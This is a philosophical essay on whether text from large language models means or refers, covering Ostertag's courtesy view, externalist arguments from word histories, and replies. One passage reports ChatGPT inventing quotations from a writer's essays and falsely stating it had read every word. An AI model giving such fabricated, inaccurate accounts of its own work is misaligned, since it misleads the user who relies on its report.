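# Gary Ostertag's courtesy view of LLM text and the externalist case that LLM words refer

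## What does it mean for LLM text to have meaning "by courtesy"?

Philosophers disagree about whether text produced by a large language model (LLM) means anything. In 2023, the philosopher Gary Ostertag argued that it lacks the kind of meaning human writing has. On his view, readers treat the text as if someone had meant it, and so supply its meaning "by courtesy". Other philosophers hold that a word can refer to a thing through its history of use, whatever its producer knows or believes, and some of them conclude that an LLM's words refer too.

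### Background

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) describes how engineers train an LLM on a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words, and gives each token a number. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. Fine-tuning repeats this on a narrower set of texts, sometimes with human feedback. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one partly at random, adds it to the sequence and starts again.

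Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, as "Peano" stands for the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. What a speaker means is a separate matter, which the philosopher Paul Grice explained through intentions. *Meaning in great ape communication*, a survey of a debate about ape gestures, presents his analysis as two conditions. The speaker intends an audience to respond in a certain way, and also intends the audience to recognise that intention. Someone who leaves muddy boots in the hall so that her family will conclude she is home meets only the first condition. Someone who calls out "I'm home" meets both, and so has a communicative intention.

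Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word its meaning or reference. Externalists hold that reference depends at least partly on facts outside the user's mind. For example, a student whose only belief about Peano is false can still refer to Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him.

### Ostertag's argument

Ostertag's *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023) is a three-page commentary in the American Journal of Bioethics on a proposal called AUTOGEN. The AUTOGEN team had fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on academics' published papers, including their own. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues recall in *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024) that they made four such models and had them draft introductions to real or hypothetical papers from a title and an abstract. In an informal evaluation, the drafts were rated better than those of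 the unmodified GPT-3. The team suggested that such models could improve academic prose and help researchers generate ideas.

Ostertag thinks these claims cannot be correct. His abstract gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Our ordinary ways of interpreting a text, and with them our notion of a coherent text, presuppose an agent who produced it with communicative intentions.
2. No such agent produces the text of an LLM.
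3. Ordinary interpretation therefore breaks down for LLM text, and any coherence or novelty in it lies "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase Ostertag takes from Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots".
4. Readers nonetheless begin by assuming that someone wrote the text in good faith. They trust its statements and expect them to form a coherent whole.
5. With LLM text this trust is misplaced, and a reader who does not check it will let falsehoods and inconsistencies through.

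Ostertag leaves open what one should think of LLMs in commercial publishing. For articles in scientific journals, he says, their use should raise alarms.

The practical half of the argument, that LLM text deserves no default trust, could survive without the metasemantic half, because a meaningful text from an unreliable source deserves no default trust either. The metasemantic half is also in some tension with the practical half, since a text with no content cannot contain a falsehood. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, press this point with a real exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays. ChatGPT's output included quotations of lines she had never written and the statement that it had read every word. When critics call such output false, they treat it as meaningful.

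A defender of the courtesy view can say that what is false is the belief that Guinzburg, or a more trusting user, forms on reading the text, rather than the text itself. Stone and Stojnić allow that one can redescribe every such case this way, but find the result cumbersome. That awkwardness counts against the view but hardly refutes it.

Ostertag also has to account for machine text that plainly does mean something. His example, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues report, is the automated email that acknowledges receipt of another email. He says that it has meaning because one can tie it directly to the psychological state of a speaker with communicative intent. Somebody chose the sentence to let correspondents know that their message had arrived, and the reply serves that purpose even if that person is asleep when the program sends it.

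Porsdam Mann and colleagues quote Ostertag as saying that "nothing analogous happens in LLMs", since nobody chose the sentence in advance or decided what it should tell the recipient. Ostertag concludes that LLM text is not "meaningful in the way that humanly-produced inscriptions and utterances are meaningful". Porsdam Mann and colleagues restate this as the stronger claim that generated text cannot convey meaning, but Ostertag's wording allows for some thinner kind of meaning.

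### The AUTOGEN authors' replies

Porsdam Mann and colleagues first object that meaning does not always require an intention. They argue that a text can have a literal meaning apart from what its writer meant, a distinction Grice also drew. Young children say meaningful things without consciously intending to convey meaning. Diagnostic software and legal contracts get meaning from their functions. How a treaty is interpreted depends on the ordinary sense of its terms and what states later do under it, as well as what the drafters intended.

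These examples show that meaning need not match what a particular producer consciously intends, but not that there can be meaning without any intentions. Grice separated literal meaning from speaker meaning, but, as Stone and Stojnić point out, he hoped to explain literal meaning in terms of speaker meaning. The child is a weak example too, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who side with Ostertag, require only implicit intentions, which a child can have. A speaker may be unable to put these intentions into words, but they show up in how her thoughts guide her speech. People drafted or designed the contracts, treaties and diagnostic programs, and other people apply them for their own purposes.

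A case from Stone and Stojnić strengthens the objection. A doctor writes a text message to remind a school-age child about a test at four o'clock but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse carries out a medical test at four. The doctor didn't mean that, but Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to have a meaning. So words can have public content that their sender never intended for this reader. But a person still chose these words and meant something by them, so the case doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether words keep their public content when nobody has chosen them.

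The next reply starts from the fact that LLMs learn from enormous quantities of human text, much of it by competent writers who meant what they wrote. Porsdam Mann and colleagues infer that the models "encapsulate" a form of linguistic knowledge, though not a conscious one, and they stress that LLMs do not choose words at random.

All of this could be true and Ostertag's premise could still hold, because knowing a language is different from intending to tell someone something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use a thought experiment to challenge the inference from absorbed patterns to meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, training would plausibly produce the same model, with the same outputs. The patterns in the model therefore do not determine on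 their own what its words mean. An externalist can accept this and reply that the words' history determines their meaning. On this view, identical outputs differ in meaning if one model was trained on English texts and the other on English\* texts. But this reply relies on where the words came from, and very little on the linguistic knowledge that Porsdam Mann and colleagues emphasise.

They emphasize the human user most. AUTOGEN was always meant for co-creation, in which a person checks the facts and edits the draft. Someone who reviews and affirms a text takes responsibility for it, even without changing a word, and so "infuses the text with the editor's own communicative intent".

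This is the best of their replies, and their own article contains an example. An AUTOGEN model wrote the article's last sentence, whose main clause begins with "we believe", and the authors say that they endorse the conclusion. Once they endorse it, "we" refers to them and the belief is theirs. It is much harder to say whom "we" referred to before that, when the model had just produced the sentence.

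That difficulty is Ostertag's point. If the editor's approval gives the text its meaning, the unedited draft may have had none. Porsdam Mann and colleagues offer this reply in case one accepts Ostertag's argument about the raw output. They disagree with him about how academics would use such models, but perhaps less than they suggest about what the models produce. His practical warning also applies to the editor, because she reads the draft with the same habit of trust that worries him. Porsdam Mann and colleagues ask for rigorous vetting, which is the right remedy, but its success depends on how rigorous the vetting actually is.

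### Designers, training texts and readers

The meaning of LLM text could be "derivative" in three different ways. It might come from the intentions of the people who designed the system, from the human texts in its training data, or from the people who read the output. Ostertag thinks readers supply it.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a machine's words can get their meaning from what its designers built it to do. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but it is there to state truths about the temperature, and when it works it states one. A printer's warning about a low cartridge is similar. Names can work this way too. Wheeler imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get messages from the same bank. Each message addressed to "Samuel" refers to only one of them, although no employee had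 either man in mind. The customer's form and the bank's standing arrangements are enough to determine which one. Wheeler extends this to LLMs using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, roughly what a thing is supposed to do. Designers built ChatGPT to give true sentences in answer to queries, and since they succeeded, Wheeler concludes, its sentences can be true or false.

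Stone and Stojnić accept this kind of explanation for older systems. Engineers who build a station sign or a weather-report program decide which data it will express and in which words. A chatbot generally has no such data, and no designer has written a grammar that links its sentences to what they convey. Its behaviour comes from large-scale automatic numerical optimisation. ChatGPT's output to Guinzburg included the phrase "those pieces", apparently about her essays, but no engineer had decided that the phrase should refer to them.

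This objection seems to me decisive against a simple version of Wheeler's account.

The comparison with thermostats is weakest here, because the makers of a thermostat decide what its numerals stand for, while the makers of an LLM have only a general aim that its answers be true. That aim can't give the sentences their meaning, since a sentence must already mean something before it can be true. Wheeler could add that the makers also intend the output to be English, with the words in their usual senses. But then the meaning would come mostly from those usual senses, and we would still need to explain how they attach to sentences that nobody composed.

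A natural answer is that the words get their senses from the training data. Koch argues along these lines for names in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend the idea that even novel text can inherit meaning from human text. Wheeler rejects Koch's version, arguing that training uses human posts only as data about sequences of words, much as one might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Some of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support for a philosophical point, though the outline agrees with public descriptions of training.

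Inherited meaning would not depend on a reader, so a page of LLM output locked in a drawer would have it. On the courtesy view, the page has no content until somebody reads it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the fullest statement of the courtesy view. They start with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like the English sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has asserted nothing. A passer-by will still read the trail as a sentence, even if she knows how it got there, and will take "bat" to mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning people attribute through such a pretence "ersatz meaning".

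Hattiangadi and Schoubye then consider a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal and has the ability to fly. They argue that there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means in this output. The user takes it to mean the animal, with good reason, because that is the only reading that makes the answer relevant, and reading it as the sports equipment would make the answer obviously false. A user who chose the sports equipment would not strictly have misunderstood the chatbot, since it had no intention for her to misunderstand, but she would have made a poor bet if she was hoping to learn something.

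The example fills a gap in Ostertag's abstract, which explains why LLM text might mislead people but not why it is so useful to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers can get true beliefs, even knowledge, from meaningless strings because they choose interpretations that are likely to inform them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses make-believe to reach a similar position and describes chatbot outputs as "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful".

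The same habit also makes errors harder to see, because a reader who settles on whichever interpretation makes the text relevant and informative is giving it the benefit of the doubt. She learns something about bats only if the text happens to be accurate.

### What better models change

AUTOGEN began with GPT-3, and current models write far better. Ostertag's argument is about intention, however, so better prose does not by itself answer it. Stone and Stojnić say that newer techniques, such as retrieving documents and reasoning step by step before answering, may make the output more coherent but if anything make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to the system. An answer to Ostertag would have to give a reason to think that models have the relevant intentions, or that meaning doesn't require them. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) accepts a conditional of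 this sort about reference but doubts that its condition holds.

Ostertag's remark about novelty is easier to challenge. Suppose a model outputs a proof of an open conjecture and a proof-checking program accepts it. People may argue about whether the symbols had meaning when the model produced them, but it would be odd to say that the proof's novelty existed only in the reader's interpretation.

The warning about unnoticed falsehoods, by contrast, depends on how often models go wrong. People trust thermometers without supposing that a thermometer means anything by its reading, and they could trust a sufficiently accurate LLM in the same way. Models are not yet that accurate in every area. Stone and Stojnić note that fabricated quotations and references have spoiled court cases and government reports, and they regard the problem as a serious obstacle to relying on AI tools when the stakes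 are high. A made-up reference in a journal article would look like any other until somebody tried to find it.

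## Can a word's history make a model's use of it refer?

An LLM that has learned only from text has never seen or tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges. This suggests a simple argument against the view that its word "apple" refers to apples. The model takes in only form, meaning strings of symbols, and the order of symbols cannot determine what they stand for. So nothing in the model's training connects its words to the world.

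Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that form cannot fix reference but deny that form is all the model takes in. People wrote the training texts using words that already referred to things. Each of those words has what Mandelkern and Linzen call a natural history, the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing it refers to. Drawing on the externalist philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they argue that such a history can give a word its reference.

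### Luke, the ants and Twin Earth

Mandelkern and Linzen also use the example of an ant trail, one that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They compare it with the same sentence texted by Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved incompleteness.

Luke's only source on Peano is a one-sentence article, which states that Peano proved the theorem in 1931. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is about Peano and is false, so Luke's beliefs about the theorem cannot be what makes the name refer to Peano.

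Luke's word is connected to Peano by its history, and the connection doesn't depend on some other belief of Luke's, such as that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a reply from Kripke to make this point. Suppose that contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel", and that later generations gave them the names we know. Luke would be wrong about what Peano's contemporaries called him too, but he would still be talking about Peano.

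The same goes for words like "water". Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but consists of another chemical, XYZ. In about 1750, ordinary speakers on both planets did not know what their liquid was made of. Their beliefs matched, yet each community's word "water" referred to its own liquid. Mandelkern and Linzen think that chemists who later worked out the composition discovered a fact about water rather than changing the meaning of the word. They conclude that the two communities' words referred to different liquids because different liquids figured in the words' histories.

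In Putnam's example, many people cannot tell elms from beeches and believe nothing about one that they don't believe about the other. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer only to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is partly because of the word's history. Following Putnam, they also think it is partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

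### From Luke to a language model

Suppose engineers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and it outputs the same falsehood about Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the model's ignorance of Peano no more prevents it from referring to him than Luke's ignorance does. They think reference depends on whether the model's use of the name leads back to Peano through the right kind of chain. They call this a tricky question, but they take models' fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that the name does lead back to him.

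They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and eventually sends one about Peano. Most people would probably accept that he had referred to Peano. If so, isolation from the things one talks about does not by itself prevent reference. But the case is weaker evidence about LLMs, because Izzy is a human who evidently wants to get out, and a sceptic can say that he refers because he has wants and intentions.

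Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by producing them. They use "word" for any string of the right shape, even a meaningless one, so that talk of the model's "words" does not assume an intention behind them. They "make no claim to a decisive argument", and in their abstract they say only that the histories of the training texts "may suffice" for reference.

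They go a little further in their conclusion, where they call the histories "in principle, enough". These statements are consistent if we distinguish the text that goes into a model from the text that comes out. The history of "Peano" can settle what the name refers to in the training data without settling whether the name keeps that reference in the model's output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make Mandelkern and Linzen sound more confident by quoting them as writing that language models "obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer". Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the published article, but the line does not appear there or in a revised version of the preprint that Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) first posted the year before. It seems to come from an earlier draft, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye place their quotations on pages 4 and 6, while the published article runs from page 1191 to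 page 1200. Even in the stronger passage, the next words make the claim depend on the model's being part of a linguistic community.

### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism itself. They point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", and they grant the argument some force for those words. But they ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" could lead back to, and where an LLM would have to be for its word "here" to pick out a place. They also hold, with the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that people, rather than words, refer. They think people can do this because their minds organise the world into concepts, and that LLMs have nothing comparable.

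The complaint about scope is fair, because Mandelkern and Linzen never say which words their argument covers. The claim about people and words is harder to use against them. If no word ever refers, Luke's "Peano" doesn't refer either, and we can still ask whether an LLM's sentence is about Peano in the way Luke's is. Baggio and Murphy come close to saying it is. They want to call a false biography of Peano false even if an LLM wrote it, and they suggest that an LLM's text is about whatever it would have been about if a person had written it.

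They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that we would learn nothing about reference from such a model, however fluent it became. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, and can explain why by pointing out that nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything.

### Ostertag's oxygen problem

Ostertag replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2025 in *Computational Linguistics*, the journal that had published their article. He criticizes what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's natural history by itself grounds its reference. He admits that they do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism about LLMs relies on it. He adds that the view leaves out Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name intend to keep its reference.

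The argument depends on what counts as an explanation. Ostertag adopts the idea that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?". On the philosopher Peter Lipton's account, a good answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Ostertag illustrates this with paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only one in ten of them. We can explain why John has paresis and José and Maryan do not by saying that only John had untreated syphilis, even though his syphilis did not guarantee that he would get paresis.

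Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H₂O among English speakers on Earth. The word's history explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because H₂O played a part in that history and XYZ, which we may assume does not exist in our part of the universe, did not. But the history does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people used the word in the presence of H₂O, they also used it in the presence of oxygen, which is therefore as much a part of the word's history as H₂O is.

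Ostertag looks for a more specific difference on the externalist's behalf. One candidate is that our use of "water" traces back to H₂O, but it also traces back to oxygen. Adding that the chain begins with an event at which somebody named the stuff does not help, because H₂O and oxygen were both present at that event.

Deference looks more promising, because English speakers as a whole could defer to chemists, though not to their own community. On this view, "water" refers to whatever is present when chemists use the word. Again this includes oxygen, so Ostertag tries the claim that chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O and have no such habit with pure oxygen. This would separate the two substances if it were true, but chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure.

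One could ignore such requests and count only what chemists say in scientific exchanges. Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to a chemist's scientific remarks but not to what she says at lunch. It is hard to see how they could do that without some beliefs or intentions about which remarks matter, which naive externalism was not supposed to require.

Scientific usage also varies. Ostertag quotes Michael Weisberg's *Water is not H2O* (2006) on a chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath. Her colleague will bring something that is mostly H₂O, with roughly the usual mixture of isotopes. If she were running an isotope-sensitive experiment, he would take the same request differently. Ostertag infers that "water" does not refer to a single chemical kind even among chemists. This complicates his own question of why the word refers to H₂O, since on Weisberg's view it doesn't quite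 do so. The contrast with oxygen still holds, because chemists don't use "water" for oxygen in either setting.

In a footnote, Ostertag considers an objection to the whole method. The objection is that "Why does 'water' refer to H₂O?" contains no hidden contrast, so externalists can answer it without answering every "rather than" that somebody adds. Ostertag replies that once everyone in the discussion knows that "water" also traces back to oxygen, saying that the word refers to H₂O because it traces back to H₂O explains nothing. He presents this as an intuitive judgement that externalists should share, whatever they think about contrasts.

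The reply is persuasive, but it shows only that a word's history doesn't fully explain its reference. Untreated syphilis is part of the reason John has paresis, even though it doesn't explain why he got it when another man with untreated syphilis did not. Ostertag himself calls the history of "water" a partial ground of its reference. This is compatible with Mandelkern and Linzen's statement, at one point, that a word's history can "largely" determine what it refers to.

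### Fixing a reference and taking it over

Another reply to Ostertag, which Mandelkern and Linzen have not made, is that a community's task of attaching a word to a thing differs from a newcomer's task of taking over the word with its reference. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, describes the philosopher Michael Devitt's version of this distinction. In "grounding", speakers who can perceive a thing attach a word to it. In "borrowing", other people get the word from them, usually without needing any true description of the thing.

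The oxygen problem is about grounding. Whatever made "water" a word for H₂O and not for oxygen happened long before anyone trained a language model. A child who learns the word today does not have to rule out oxygen, and neither did a speaker in 1750, who did not know that water contained any. If the child can take over a reference that earlier speakers fixed, the oxygen problem gives us no reason to think that an LLM can't.

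The same difficulty appears in older work on human reference, where it is called the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". In Devitt and Kim Sterelny's example, somebody points at an echidna and names its kind. The animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so why does the name stand for echidnas rather than one of these broader groups? Personal names raise a similar question. In *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Papic (2024) asks what makes "Felix" the name of a kitten rather than of the kitten minus its hair, or of the kitten during a short stretch of its life. The same question applies to "Peano", but nobody concludes from it that Luke fails to refer.

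Devitt and Sterelny's solution is to add a description in the namer's mind, such as "that species of animal". The mental state this adds belongs to the namer, not the borrower.

Max Deutsch has defended a purely causal answer instead. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the cause is its heat, not its acidity. Likewise, Deutsch argues, when Adam sees an elephant and names it, he names it because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic objects that too many features pass this test. Adam would not have named the elephant if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, or if he had not intended to name anything, yet "elephant" does not refer to any of these facts.

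Reinikainen suggests a more selective test, under which the word refers to whatever property explains most of the features that the namers perceived. For water, this is its molecular structure, which explains its boiling and freezing points and why it dissolves so many things. Reinikainen does not discuss oxygen, but the test seems to exclude it. Rust and carbon dioxide also contain oxygen but are nothing like water, so the mere presence of oxygen explains few of water's familiar features.

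If this works, H₂O and oxygen differ in a way that doesn't require anyone to have true beliefs about water. But the difference still depends on what the namers perceived, so the account isn't quite naive externalism. Papic's point about intentions also still applies, because people name things intentionally.

It matters little for LLMs which of these solutions is right, because each concerns the people who first attached the word to the thing, and those people had perceptions, intentions and beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a later user can refer without having experienced the referent or being able to recognise it, which is compatible with earlier users having had both the experience and the ability.

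Ostertag could fairly respond that Mandelkern and Linzen blur the distinction themselves, since they write without qualification that natural histories ground reference. More importantly, he could say that borrowing has its own conditions. Devitt and Kripke both treat borrowing as an intentional act. If they are right, an LLM with no intentions could not borrow "water", even though the word's reference was already fixed. But that argument does not depend on the oxygen problem.

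### What Ostertag accepts

Mandelkern and Linzen do not appear to have published an answer to Ostertag or to Baggio and Murphy. In their replies, Ostertag thanks Mandelkern for comments, and Baggio and Murphy thank both Mandelkern and Linzen.

Ostertag's reply does not defend the courtesy view, the idea that readers supply the meaning of LLM text. It cites *Meaning by Courtesy* in a footnote, as one of several sources of doubt about whether LLM text is meaningful, and does not discuss the idea further. He does connect reference to meaning, writing that if LLM text does not refer, almost all of the generated text we care about is meaningless. But one could accept everything he says about oxygen and still think that LLM text inherits its meaning from human writing.

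In his conclusion, Ostertag attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen the claim that if naive externalism is true, nothing in principle prevents LLM outputs from referring. He says he doubts this conditional, which is puzzling, because his argument is aimed at naive externalism. If history alone grounded reference, it would be hard to deny that words with the right history refer. Perhaps he means that an LLM's "water" would have no definite referent because the word's history doesn't settle whether it refers to H₂O or oxygen, but then our "water" wouldn't have one either.

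Ostertag also holds that if we can make sense of LLMs having referential intentions, or if deference is not essential to reference, then nothing in principle stops their outputs from referring. He doubts that either condition is met. But he has still given up the argument from isolation, because his view allows that an LLM with the right intentions could refer to apples without ever having tasted one.

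## Does referring require an intention or membership of a community?

Kripke thought that people pass a name along a chain, and that each person who receives it must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Suppose you hear of Napoleon and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark. You got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but you are not referring to him when you use it for the aardvark.

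On Kripke's account, a speaker's "Nixon" refers to Nixon because she learned the name from someone who used it for Nixon and because she intends to refer to the same person. Ostertag thinks the second condition makes Kripke's account an objection to any quick argument from externalism to LLM reference. A word's history meets only the first condition, which is why Ostertag's own conditions for LLM reference concern intentions and deference. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch avoid the problem by rejecting the intention condition.

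The aardvark example supports the condition less than it seems to. The aardvark's owner intends to use the name for something else, so the example shows that a competing intention breaks the chain. It doesn't show what happens when a person or system repeats a name with no intention at all, which is how sceptics describe an LLM.

### Thick and thin intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the intention requirement from a thin one. On the thick version, a speaker refers to Peano only if she intends to refer to whoever fits her main beliefs about him. Luke's case refutes this, because he intends to speak of whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, yet he refers to Peano.

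On the thin version, the speaker intends her word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. She needn't put this intention into words, since plenty of people refer successfully without thinking about reference. It would be enough for her to have an implicit sense of belonging to a community and an implicit aim of using words as it does. Luke has these, unlike ants, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether LLMs could have them.

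Two points give weak support to the idea that LLMs have intentions. People happily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, though they may be speaking loosely. An LLM may also learn to model writers' communicative intentions because this helps it predict their next words. But a detective can work out what a suspect intends without intending it too, and an LLM could likewise model an intention without having it.

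Someone might object that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. That is a good reply to anyone who demands reflection. It has less force against someone who thinks that children have simple thoughts and desires and that models have none, because that person applies the same standard to both.

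Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this position. They attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a principle they call "weak deference": if someone acquires a word by interacting with a community, her use of it has the meaning it has there. The aardvark's owner is a counterexample, because she acquired "Napoleon" this way. But Mandelkern and Linzen's published wording is more careful. They conclude that membership makes a speaker *able* to refer with the word, and the owner can still talk about the emperor when she wants to.

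Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the missing requirement is a concept. Their version of Luke, called Lucy, reads the false sentence about Peano and forms a concept of him. She can combine it with her other concepts, for example to wonder where he lived, and these thoughts lead her to use his name. Her implicit intention to defer is nothing more than this. If she later named an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept, and whichever concept led her to use the name would determine which Peano she was talking about.

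They argue that LLMs cannot have such concepts. Software splits text into tokens based on how often sequences of characters occur, so the tokens don't show which pieces have a meaning. Engineers train similar networks on brain scans and proteins, and nothing in the numbers a network processes marks them as language. Models are trained to predict tokens, so if they have beliefs at all, those beliefs are about which tokens go together. A New Yorker who tells you how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU remembers where the F train goes, but on their view an LLM has no memory of either place.

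Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, criticise this way of arguing. They call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to minimise prediction errors. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained solely on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered the part that encoded one square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board.

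The transcripts contained no picture of the board, so a network can learn to track something its tokens don't display. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on a patchwork of local rules rather than a coherent model of the game, and New York is much more complicated than Othello. Still, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't rule out concepts just by describing how a model encodes text.

### Fruit or bird?

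Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another reason to think that a general aim of conforming to the community is not enough. The community may use the same word for different things. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. If a person said it, we would normally settle the matter by asking her which she meant.

Mandelkern and Linzen think we can settle which sense a word like "kiwi" has in a model's output without appealing to intentions. The surrounding sentences may help, perhaps by mentioning a zoo. The other words the model could have output may help too, since other birds should have been more probable if "kiwi" is the bird. They also cite a 2019 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word (the lists of numbers that represent it inside the model) formed separate clusters for its different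 senses.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye appear to contradict this. They say that a model encodes "bat", for example, in the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment. If so, the vector can't determine which one the output is about.

The two sides are describing different vectors. A model first looks up a vector for each token, which is the same every time the token occurs. Each layer then updates that vector using information from other tokens in the text. In the example from *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), "bank" starts with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank", but its vectors in later layers can differ. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the input vector but wrong if they mean the later ones.

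In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed these later vectors through three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each model they used more than 150 pairs of sentences that shared a word with two unrelated senses, and about 90 pairs in which the senses were related, as with the two kinds of mouse. The word's two vectors differed most in the middle layers and then grew more alike, while the model's next-token predictions differed most in the final layers.

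Scott and colleagues tested whether the vectors affected the output by moving a vector from one sentence into the other and measuring how far the predictions shifted. They conclude that even the fairly similar vectors in late layers drive the output. But one of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the vectors at "bank" would be identical in both sentences, and swapping them would change nothing. Swapping vectors from the end of the sentences would carry over the whole context along with the sense of "bank". The experiment is therefore better evidence that models use context than that they use a separable word sense.

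When a model outputs "Kim won't eat the kiwi", it computes a vector for "kiwi" only after choosing the word, when it takes the word back in to continue the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye want a state that *leads* the speaker to use the word, so we should look at the model's state just before "kiwi". Mandelkern and Linzen's point about rival words applies to that state. If "penguin" was a likely alternative and "mango" was not, the model already favored words for birds.

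Could such a state be an intention? In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that kind of bat. Most of us would still say that Sita has said something false. What she said depends on her thought, even when the context favours another reading.

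A model's internal state could play a similar part, because it might favour the bird even where the surrounding text suggests the fruit. Internal evidence is therefore more valuable than context. Readers can use context to find the best interpretation, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye already accept that they can do this for a text with no meaning of its own.

Millière and Buckner explain that researchers test for such states by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from the model's activity, and then altering that activity to see whether the output changes accordingly. Success would show that the state carries the information and that the model uses it. Saying that the state *misrepresents* something also requires a theory of what the state is for. None of this would show that the model aims to use "kiwi" as English speakers do. At best, experiments can show that something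 in the model disambiguates words, which is the role Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to intentions.

The evidence about named individuals has a similar limit. Millière and Buckner describe research that found "binding ID" vectors, which link each entity in a text to its attributes. These vectors could help a model distinguish two people in a story. But they would work equally well for invented characters, so they can't connect a name to a particular person outside the text.

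### Joining a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether an LLM belongs to our speech community. As evidence that it does, they point out that LLMs converse in fairly ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. Perhaps members must also draw the usual inferences. People who can't tell an elm from a beech, for example, still know that an elm is a tree. LLMs should be able to meet this requirement, because links between words are what they learn best. They may even belong to many communities, since their training texts come from many groups.

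This evidence is weak, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge when they call it only "prima facie". Someone who thinks LLM text is meaningless would also expect it to read like the writing of community members, because engineers trained the model on that writing. Ostertag asks in a footnote what it could even mean for an AI tool to engage in a practice.

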